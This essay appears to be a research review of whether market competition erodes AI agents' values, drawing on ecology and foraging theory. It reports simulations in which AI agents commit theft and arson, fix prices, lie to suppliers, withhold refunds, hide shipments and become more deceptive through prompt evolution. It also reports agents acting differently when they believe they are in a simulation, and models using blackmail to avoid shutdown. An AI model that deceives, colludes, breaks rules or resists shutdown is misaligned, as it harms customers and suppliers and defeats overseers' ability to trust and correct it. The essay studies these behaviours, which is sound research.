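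Railsback and his colleagues have used this approach to model trout and salmon in rivers, where hundreds of patches differ in food and danger. Their simulated fish reproduced several responses that biologists had seen in real fish, including those to competition, temperature and predators. These results are encouraging, but a model with so many parts can be fitted to the evidence in more ways than the marginal value theorem can. Railsback also warns against replacing theory with decision rules that a computer has learned. Such a rule solves the problem it was trained on, but we cannot safely assume it will work under other conditions.

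Under this approach, a forecaster has to specify how each animal decides and then simulate the result. They can't look up the best response to the environment, because the animals are part of each other's environment.

### Conditions for a good forecast

Foraging theory has always depended on conditions like these. *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation* lists several of its general assumptions, including that foraging affects fitness, that animals at least partly inherit how they forage, and that researchers know how the two are related. The successes and failures in animals suggest a longer list. Its items come from different species and kinds of test, so they don't show which condition matters most. Forecasts from the environment were most reliable when:

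1. The behavior was closely tied to reproductive success, as a lone fig wasp's sex ratio is.
2. The animals' ancestors had often met the situation, as with the more accurate forecasts for Herre's fig wasps.
3. Selection was strong and kept favoring the same behavior for many generations. If the best choice keeps changing, a population may never catch up with it.
4. Some animals already behaved in the better way, and their offspring inherited it. Otherwise the phenotypic gambit fails.
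5. Researchers chose the currency before they saw the behavior, or tested a revised currency on new observations.
6. They knew the main constraints, including what the animal could sense and remember and how long it took to catch its prey.
7. The environment still resembled the one in which the behavior had evolved. A mayfly's response to polarized light predicts good egg-laying sites along a stream, but not beside a road.

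## How AI agents behave when they compete in the same environment

Ecologists mostly compared animals with similar goals in different environments. With AI agents, researchers can instead keep the environment fixed and change the model. If behavior then changes, the difference between the models caused it, though that difference could be in abilities rather than values. To learn whether competition makes models behave more alike, researchers would also need to vary the strength of the competition, as in the two-by-two example of Models A and B.

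### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, presented in May 2026, is a simulated town where AI agents live continuously for weeks. They keep diaries, remember their relationships and vote on proposals at the town hall. They lose energy over time and die if they don't do enough to earn more. Their software tools let them message, hug, punch or intimidate each other, and commit arson. The town's rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents can break them.

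Emergence AI ran five copies of the town with ten agents in each. The agents had the same ten roles every time, such as engineer, explorer and conflict mediator. A single model ran all the agents in four of the towns, and a mixture of models ran those in the fifth.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten alive on day 16 |
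| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town collapsed after about 4 days |
| Mixture | 352 | Seven dead, three left |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising on day 15 |

Gemini's town had far more crimes in total than Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, and both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's agents had a low crime rate, but they also failed to do what would have kept them alive. Agents that passive are unlikely to commit crimes whatever their values, so their low crime rate is poor evidence of good values. Claude's low crime rate is better evidence, because its agents were active enough to survive and to cast 332 votes on 58 proposals.

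The Claude agents in the mixed town committed crimes, including theft and intimidation. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole "ecosystem" and not of a model alone, and suggests that the Claude agents picked up bad norms from their neighbors in order to compete or survive. They may also have been retaliating, or trying to deter agents that had already threatened them. Or they may tend to go along with their neighbors, since the Claude agents in their own town voted in favor 98% of the time. Agents with that tendency would obey the law only when their neighbors did.

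An experimenter could narrow down why the Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town by moving them to a town of their own. Their crimes should stop if they had only been defending themselves. But they might go on stealing from each other if they had recorded new norms in their diaries and memories, even though the underlying model hadn't changed.

The models behaved very differently when each had a town to itself. Claude's agents committed no crimes, while Gemini's averaged 68 each. Claude's behavior shifted when its neighbors changed, but we can't tell from the mixed town's total of 352 crimes whether the two models became more alike. Suppose each Claude agent there committed 10 crimes and each Gemini agent 60. The gap between them would have narrowed from 68 to 50. If each Gemini agent had instead committed 90, the gap would have widened to 80, even though Claude's conduct would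 have worsened by the same amount.

The mixed town had fewer crimes than Gemini's town. Emergence AI also suggests that mixing models may partly prevent runaway escalation, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the mixed town's ten agents died, after which its crime count stopped rising.

### Twenty-five agents and three factories

Claude and Grok differ in far more than their values, so comparing their towns can't isolate the effect of values. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a simulation called CIVA, which ran 25 agents on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and changed only the values in the prompt.

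In CIVA, each agent chooses one of three factories every day, and the agents working at each factory share its output equally. An agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources and needs about 1 a day to stay alive, so it would last about eight days if it earned nothing. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 could pay its daily fee for 250 days without earning anything. Agents in CIVA can also explore, send messages, give resources away, attack each other or merge.

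A factory's output depends on its capacity and on how many agents, *n*, work there:

output = capacity ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6)))

Six workers produce half of a factory's capacity, and twelve produce about 86%. The three factories have a combined capacity of 25 units a day. If it were split equally among them, which it wasn't, an agent alone in a factory would get about 1.5 units a day, two would get just under 1 each, and eight would get about 0.67 each. Each additional agent reduces what the others get, so agents have a reason to get rid of their coworkers.

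They also have a reason to cooperate. If a merger added the capacities together, 25 agents in one large factory would receive almost exactly 1 unit each, just enough to keep them all alive. Because these two ways to survive are so different, an agent's values would plausibly determine which one it tried.

The values came from a framework by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic human values, including benevolence, security, power and tradition. In each experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the prompt to strengthen or weaken one value, and measured the change with a psychological questionnaire. They then scored the run by its average population, as a fraction of the original 25 agents. If all 25 were alive for the first half of the run and 10 for the second, the score would be 0.7.

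When the agents lacked benevolence or security, the community quickly collapsed. When the prompt stressed power or stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement), the population stayed low throughout. Conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition produced a brief boom, which surprised the researchers because many cultures consider tradition a central value.

They also varied the share of agents with a given value, in steps of 25 percentage points. Outcomes changed abruptly when only about a quarter of the agents, or roughly six out of 25, lacked benevolence. A strong desire for power caused an abrupt change when around three-quarters of the agents, or 19, had it. Because the steps were so large, the real tipping points could be quite far from these figures. But a forecaster who knew the average level of benevolence could clearly go wrong by assuming that each loss of it does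 equal damage.

The CIVA communities diverged even though they faced identical and severe scarcity. This is evidence that values can affect behavior even when agents are struggling to survive. It is weaker evidence about trained values, because every agent had the same training. An agent told that it cares little about others may attack them because it is following the prompt, and scarcity might override a value learned in training more or less easily than one given in a prompt.

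The experiment also doesn't measure the competitive cost *s*, because its score describes the whole community. A value could raise that score while putting the agents that hold the value at a disadvantage. For example, if 20 benevolent agents feed 5 selfish ones through a shortage, the population stays high, but the selfish agents end up with larger reserves and would do better in the next shortage.

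### Price cartels at the vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena gives agents more slack than CIVA does, but Andon Labs has used it to compare many models with different training. Customers there almost always choose the cheapest option, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026), so rivals have a strong reason to agree on prices.

Suppose two agents buy cola for $1 a can and share 100 customers. If both charge $2.50, each sells 50 cans and makes $75. An agent that cuts its price to $2.40 gets all the customers and makes $140. If the other responds and a price war drives both prices down to $1.10, each makes only $5. Both would like an agreement to keep prices high, but either could make more in the short run by breaking it.

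Claude Opus 4.6 organized such an agreement in the arena and recruited all three competitors, according to the fan site Claude World. It also falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer, and got a 40% discount.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, invented quotes in the same way and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers asked for. It lost in the arena to GPT-5.5, which quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded everyone. GPT-5.5 won without deceiving anybody, though it did take part in price cartels in that round.

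Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one game it agreed with two rivals to raise prices and charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It often threatened a price war if others lowered their prices. Andon Labs found none of the other deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

In June, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed against a new model, Claude Fable 5, in five games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5, which came last, proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. The models behaved differently even though all three had the same prompt and the same chance to profit from a cartel.

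Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and so had more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate with rivals was also more than twice as high, which suggests that it was more inclined to collude.

### Broken truces

The July games matched Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were, according to TechFeed. They could therefore judge each other only by conduct, so a developer's reputation for honesty couldn't help its model.

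TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Judging which agent was the least trustworthy also requires knowing how many truces each one made. If Opus 5 had made 22 and Kimi K3 two, both would have broken half of them.

Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible crime under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later proposed dividing up products with its rivals or setting minimum prices. Agents could report such conduct to management, but every report got the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

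Opus 5 finished the July arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and far ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average in this competition, but the Andon Labs leaderboard shows that this was its average when it ran a machine alone. The error makes it look as if the model that broke the most truces also won.

Claude's behavior had changed again by September. Opus 5 had tended to form cartels, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in four games and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs. The newer model could still have fixed prices, so no one could have predicted the change from the rules of the arena alone, and it probably came from how Anthropic had trained the model.

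In the September games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and wrote itself a note to hide duplicate shipments as a matter of policy. All three models lied, but each committed a different mix of offenses, so their conduct was only broadly similar.

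### Was honesty a disadvantage?

If competition is to remove honest agents, dishonesty has to help the others win. The vending results give surprisingly little sign of this.

The cost of refunds is the easiest to measure. TechRepublic reports that over six games in July, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore gave up about $109 per game, or roughly 1.5% of what it would otherwise have had at the end of the year. If refunds bring in no extra business and each game counts as one round, the competitive cost *s* is about 0.015. Selection would need several hundred rounds to remove a value with a disadvantage that small. Differences in skill mattered far more in these games, as GPT-5.6 Sol finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5 and $4,200 ahead of Kimi K3 despite its refunds.

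The financial effect of honesty toward suppliers is harder to estimate, because a successful lie can lower the price of every later order. But GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest single-player score, never lied, according to Andon Labs. It averaged $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, which did lie. Astra is much more expensive to run, at $810 a year in fees compared with $104 for Sol. After those fees, an owner would still have about $380 more with Astra.

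Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and did much worse, but its honesty explains at most part of the difference. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and some of those may reflect a refusal to bluff. Honesty doesn't explain why it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, or why it often left its machine mostly empty.

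Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much worse with its reasoning effort set to the maximum than on a lower setting, because it forgot more. At the maximum, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its memory sooner and made it summarize its history more often. Agents with the same training could therefore look more or less competitive depending on how much they can remember.

Similarly, Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels can't explain why it earned less than Opus 5 on the main leaderboard ($9,235 against $11,182), because those scores come from single-player runs, where an agent has nobody to form a cartel with. In the arena, Opus 5.5 finished with more money than Opus 5 had, although it faced different rivals.

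These results don't rule out that honesty reduces earnings, since GPT-6 Astra might have earned even more by lying. A fair test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in honesty, similar to the selfish and moral versions of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained, and measure which gained market share.

Agents can also do badly in competition because of mistakes that have nothing to do with ethics. In the arena, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, because it had decided on "premium positioning". Anyone forecasting from its incentives would have expected a price cut. With more scarcity, such an agent would go bankrupt, and this selection would make prices across the market look more alike, even though the agent had never responded to its incentives.

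### With and without rivals

In the vending tests, the same models run machines both alone and beside rivals. The September results from Andon Labs can be used to compare their earnings.

| Model | Average alone | Average in the arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition narrowed the gap in earnings between the best and worst model from about $5,200 to $2,600, probably because an efficient agent can't keep a wide profit margin when customers can walk to a cheaper machine. This is the clearest convergence in the vending results, but it doesn't show that the agents behaved alike, because an agent that lied to its suppliers can finish with a similar balance to one that bought well.

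In July, Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone ($11,182 to $9,619) but finished behind it in the arena. One possible reason is that an agent that keeps breaking truces soon has no partners left. Another is chance, since the leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,100 on Opus 5's single-player average.

Agents also lied in solo runs, where they had no rival. In one, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Grok 4.7 also invented a quote while playing alone.

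These lies came from the incentive to pay less, which an agent has with or without competitors. If competition makes lying more common, researchers should see more lies per negotiation in the arena than in solo runs. If it makes models behave more alike, their lying rates should also differ less in the arena. Lies would be fairly easy to count because Andon Labs already defines them strictly, treating a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or deliberately made the number up.

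The results over time look a little like convergence. In the spring, Claude models lied to suppliers and GPT-5.5 didn't, but by September GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all did. However, this change came with new model releases, and the arena hadn't become more competitive. GPT-6 Astra was also honest, so OpenAI's own models now differ from each other.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* provides stronger evidence that different models can end up alike. In its simulation, cooperative strategies came out ahead for most models, though the models differed more in how often the leading strategy won than in which strategy usually won.

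### What the prompt asked for

The prompt in Vending-Bench tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance. Readers of the results have disagreed about whether lies the agent tells under that instruction reveal anything about its values. An honest person can play a board game that involves bluffing, and an agent might take the instruction as permission to bluff. But everybody at a board game knows that bluffing is part of it, whereas the vending prompt doesn't mention deception. Many people would refuse to cheat customers even if their boss told them to do whatever it takes.

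Some versions of the arena put agents under even more pressure. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt for that model included a threat to shut down agents that made too little money. An agent that lied under that threat might have been obeying the instruction to maximize profit, trying to avoid being shut down, or both. Anthropic released the model to selected organizations in April.

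All the models receive the same prompt, so it can't explain why they behave differently from each other, but it may well explain why so many of them misbehave. The prompt in *Emergence World*, by contrast, explicitly prohibited theft and deception and gave the town no overall goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes there in a town of its own, while Opus 4.6, from the same generation of Claude models, organized a cartel when told to maximize its balance. The models and the offenses differ, but the comparison suggests that Claude's good conduct depends partly on being told the rules.

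Gemini's agents had the same rules as Claude's and committed 683 crimes, so clear rules aren't enough for every model, though they do seem to help in general. TechRepublic describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in all the models tested. Andon Labs could run a similar comparison by adding a sentence to the vending prompt that tells the model not to lie. A model that then stopped lying would have been treating dishonesty as something the owner wanted, which is much less worrying than continuing to lie despite the instruction.

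### Knowing that it is a simulation

Agents often realize that the vending business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If an agent lies only because it believes that nobody will be hurt, it will behave worse in a simulation than in a real shop.

The bias can also go the other way. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought collusion was probably against the rules and the simulation might punish it. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Both models refused in these cases, but a forecaster should expect them to behave differently in a market where nobody is checking.

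Fable 5's behavior is harder to interpret. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered it again later in the same run as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. If it had lied and colluded because it believed nothing in the simulation mattered, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easy an offense is to detect, since quiet collusion is harder to spot than outright fraud. Alternatively, the model might have learned a firm rule against insurance fraud in training and only a vague one against collusion. Only the first explanation predicts that Fable 5 would commit fraud once it was sure that nobody could find out.

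Testing agents with real customers would remove much of this uncertainty. But in Andon Labs' real-world contest, the agents have had very little business in which they could act honestly or dishonestly. One of them, a shop called Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, according to the contest's page.

### How much a few games can show

Long simulations are expensive, so most of these results are based on a few runs. The crime figures for the five towns come from one run of each. Emergence AI repeated the experiment several times and found that the numbers varied but the overall character of each town stayed the same. This consistency supports the contrast between Claude's town and Gemini's, but not any claim about whether Gemini's agents tend to commit more crimes than Grok's.

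In business simulations outside the arena, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The evidence for a difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is much stronger. Opus 5 formed cartels in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a split that would occur by chance only once in 210 times.

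An agent's behavior depends partly on which agents it competes against. The same model, GPT-5.5, joined cartels in one round and refused every invitation in the next. Opus 4.8 accepted cartel invitations from Fable 5 in June, but it would have received none if both of its rivals had been models that never propose them. Games within a round usually have the same rivals, so running more of them gives a better estimate of how a model behaves against those rivals, but doesn't show how it would behave against others. Opus 5.5 has not yet faced a rival as persistent as Fable 5 in the arena.

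## Whether competition changes the values of AI agents over time

Every vending game starts with the models as their developers released them. A lie that works in one game doesn't make the model more likely to lie in the next, so these games can't show whether competition has a lasting effect. To test that, researchers have to train or copy the winners and then test the resulting models.

### Training models on what wins

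El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on messages that had beaten a competing message. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to be accurate as well as to succeed. For example, they instructed them to write sales pitches that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

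GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 personas, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two messages about the same product, candidate or story, commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou used two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each persona would say about the two messages. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for each job, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harm. The table gives the results for text feedback. Harm means misrepresentation in sales and, in the other two jobs, figures that weren't in the source material.

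| Job and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

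Both models' campaign statements also became more populist, and both encouraged unsafe behavior slightly more often on social media.

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior. The gains and harms are not directly comparable, because the gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases, mostly from a low base. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand.

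Two of the pairs of figures also combine results from different experiments. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales under rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% figure comes from training with text feedback. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harm. Only the social media figures describe one model trained in one way.

The small number of extra lies suggests honesty was hardly a disadvantage in sales. With text feedback, Llama won 5.9 points more than an even split, while misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, misrepresentation would explain about a twentieth of the gain. If growth depended entirely on sales, leaving those pitches out would be a competitive disadvantage *s* of at most 0.006. By the same calculation, invented figures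 could explain up to two-fifths of Qwen's gain on social media, with *s* as high as 0.054. Both estimates would be too low if the check for false claims missed mild exaggeration.

In a survey about 49 products, 38 people also preferred the trained Llama's description to the original model's 56% of the time. But they saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't punish a false claim by returning the product or leaving a bad review.

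### Where the harm was absent or reversed

On social media, Llama won more contests after training but made up fewer figures, 29% fewer with text feedback and 15% fewer with rejection fine-tuning. It evidently didn't need to make up more figures to succeed with that audience. In sales, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43% while barely changing its success rate, so a model can pick up a bad habit that doesn't help it win.

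El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more often after training, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populism rose by 18% and 19% on average. Invented figures in campaign statements showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 6%. Training reduced harm in 7 of 20 comparisons with this audience, compared with 2 of 20 with the original one.

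The result therefore depends on what the audience rewards. It is strongest for misrepresentation and populism, but populism is also the least clear example of a lost value, because a candidate's staff can write "take back" or "fight for the people" without saying anything false.

### Changed values or changed habits?

El and Zou's training altered the models themselves, so the change was more than a response to incentives and could persist after the contest ended. But they tested each model only at the job it had trained for, so their results don't show whether a sales model lost some of its honesty or only learned a misleading style of advertising. If it lost some of its honesty, it should mislead people outside advertisements too, such as when it summarizes a medical report or explains a mistake to its employer.

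A sales model's exaggerations could spread to its other work or stay confined to sales. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained two models on documents about different specifications, which are statements of how a model should behave. They then gave both models the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. Whether the exaggerations spread may therefore depend on what the developer taught the sales model beforehand.

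El and Zou also compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen messages might have produced some of the same changes, and a comparison group trained that way would have shown how much of the effect came from choosing winners. Their experiment is good evidence that training on winning messages can create habits that break an explicit instruction, but weak evidence that such training changes a model's values.

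### Copying the survivors

The simulation in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) did include a comparison without selection. The researchers gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

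One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for errors but charged 1 unit for each token, a small piece of text that a language model writes. In a third, neutral version, agents neither earned nor paid anything, and the researchers replaced two of them at random each round.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
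|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rules, so they couldn't have adapted deliberately. The change came from selection among prompts. Prompts that survived in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

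That market left agents almost no room to use extra tokens. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Even an agent that used 160, the final average, would have lasted only 17 rounds. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

Accuracy disappeared there because the agents that wrote out their working were more often right but also used more tokens, not because accuracy itself was a disadvantage. Biologists call such traits correlated, because selection on one also changes the other. Some values could disappear in the same way. If an honest agent uses tokens to check its facts before it writes to a customer, a market that charges for every token may select against honesty even if no one gains from lies.

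The neutral version also helps separate the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. Without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, probably because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more careful. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the transmission term was positive and that selection for cheap answers more than offset it.

None of this changed a trained value, because every agent used the same model throughout. An owner could presumably recover the original accuracy by restoring the original prompt. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment that compared models, in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no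 reliable increase with Gemini 1.5 and declined with GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral comparison, but it suggests that the same selection rule can push differently trained agents in opposite directions.

### Who does the selecting

Bankruptcy determined which traits spread in that simulation. In real markets, customers, developers and the agents themselves would all influence this, and they may favor different traits.

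Owners choose which agent to use, and they can see its profits more easily than its lies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates such choices by having less successful users copy the model and general instructions of more successful ones. An owner who copies a profitable rival can spread dishonesty without intending to. The people who deal with agents also affect which ones succeed, since a supplier that catches an agent lying can refuse its next order. Their interests differ from the owner's because a false quote may save the owner money that the supplier loses.

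Developers decide what goes into the next model, so unlike a market, they can select against a trait that wins in competition. A farmer can likewise refuse to breed from a bull that beats every other bull. The comparison with animal breeding appears in a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI able to evolve could bring about a major evolutionary transition, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry responded with a reply titled "Domesticated, not feral".

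Breeding is a reasonable comparison for today's models, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Breeders also face competition, because they have to sell their animals. Selecting for one trait can also produce others that breeders don't want. For example, chickens bred to grow quickly often have weak legs.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a further problem for model developers. Developers often train a new model on answers that an older "teacher" model wrote, and some of the teacher's faults pass to the new one. Engels and Nanda studied several such faults in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Removing the relevant training examples often didn't remove the fault. For some small sets of examples, having a different model write the answers got rid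 of both faults, while dropping the same examples did not. Similarly, a breeder who removes every visibly aggressive animal can fail to eliminate aggression if the remaining animals still carry the trait.

Agents can also copy each other or revise their own instructions without a developer's involvement. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own prompts after reflecting on the results. Across 50 scenarios and six agents, they became more deceptive. Deceptive strategies worked better in unfamiliar tasks than honest ones, which often failed outside the situation where an agent had developed them. The agents also increasingly made excuses for their deception. Because no model's training changed, this is closer to response than to value erosion. However, agents that save and share such prompts could spread deception much faster than developers release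 new models.

### Ecology's conditions applied to AI agents

Ecologists made their best forecasts under seven conditions, and competing AI agents meet some of these much better than others.

For competition to change a trait over time, the trait must be closely tied to reproductive success. Token use met this condition in the simulated arithmetic market, because agents that wrote too much soon went bankrupt. Honesty often doesn't meet it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds barely reduced its balance in the vending games.

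Language models have learned from a lot of text about business, but most have probably had little training in markets full of other AI agents. They may resemble the fig wasps that chose poor sex ratios in figs more crowded than those their ancestors usually met. This could change quickly if developers start training models in simulated markets.

One condition is strong selection in a constant direction over many generations. Prompts can meet this condition, since 25 rounds were enough to transform them in the arithmetic markets. Models don't meet it, because new ones arrive too slowly and their developers keep changing direction. For example, Claude models' willingness to collude fell, rose and fell again during 2026.

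An agent's copies inherit its model exactly and its prompt almost exactly, more faithfully than any animal passes on its traits. Prompts vary widely, but models vary little because a handful of developers supply most of a market.

A forecaster has to choose in advance a currency, which is the quantity an agent is assumed to maximize. This is easier for forecasters of AI agents than for ecologists, because an agent's owner usually states the currency in the prompt. But training may have given the agent other aims, and El and Zou's models had an explicit instruction to be accurate as well as persuasive.

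Developers know how much an agent can remember and which tools it has. They know much less about which profitable actions its training stops it from taking, and they often find out only when a new opportunity arises.

The condition that AI agents meet least well is working in an environment like the one that shaped their behavior. A model that learned to be honest in conversations with people may go to work in a market where it exchanges thousands of messages with other models. It may also treat a real market like a simulation, or the reverse, much as the mayflies treated asphalt like water when they laid eggs on it.

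Forecasts based only on incentives should therefore be most accurate about prices, token use and how prompts evolve. They should be least accurate about whether a newly released model will lie or collude, because predicting that requires knowing how the developer trained it.

### A balance between loss and repair

The earlier arithmetic on value erosion assumed that nobody restores a lost value. Suppose instead that developers restore it each round in a fraction *u* of the agents that lack it. Let *p* be the share of agents that hold the value. Competition reduces the holders by a factor of 1 − *s* relative to the others, so the share without the value rises from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *sp*). After the repairs,

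new share without the value = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *sp*)

This share stops changing when 1 − *u* equals 1 − *sp*, so the long-run share of holders is

*p* = *u* ÷ *s*

If *u* is at least as large as *s*, repair keeps up with any loss and eventually every agent holds the value.

If *s* is 0.05 and *u* is 0.02, for example, the balance is 40%. Competition then raises the share without the value from 60% to about 61.2%, and restoring the value in 2% of those agents brings the share back to 60%. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured *s* and *u* for a real market of AI agents.

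| Long-run share holding the value | *u* = 0 | *u* = 0.01 | *u* = 0.02 | *u* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| *s* = 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| *s* = 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A modest amount of repair can therefore preserve a value that is only a slight disadvantage. Repair also slows a value's decline. When *s* is 0.05, a value held by 99% of agents falls to 50% in 90 rounds without repair, but takes about 183 rounds if *u* is 0.02.

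The model's most doubtful assumption is that repair reaches every kind of agent. If a rival developer never restores the value and none of its agents hold it, the repairing developer's agents, 40% of which do, grow about 2% more slowly per round than the rival's. A rival that started with 1% of the market would then have 99% after roughly 455 rounds. If the repairing developer restored the value in all its agents, the rival would reach that share after 180 rounds. When only some developers repair the value, competition therefore selects against those developers rather than against individual agents, unless something also makes the value less of a disadvantage.

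In practice, repair is also less steady than in the model. A developer that replaces an old AI model everywhere can restore a value in all its agents in one day, then do nothing about it for months. If agents spread successful prompts every hour, many rounds of loss could occur between repairs.

### How well repair works

Training restores a value only if it changes what the model does outside the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fault in Anthropic's earlier models, which sometimes used blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for instance to avoid being shut down.

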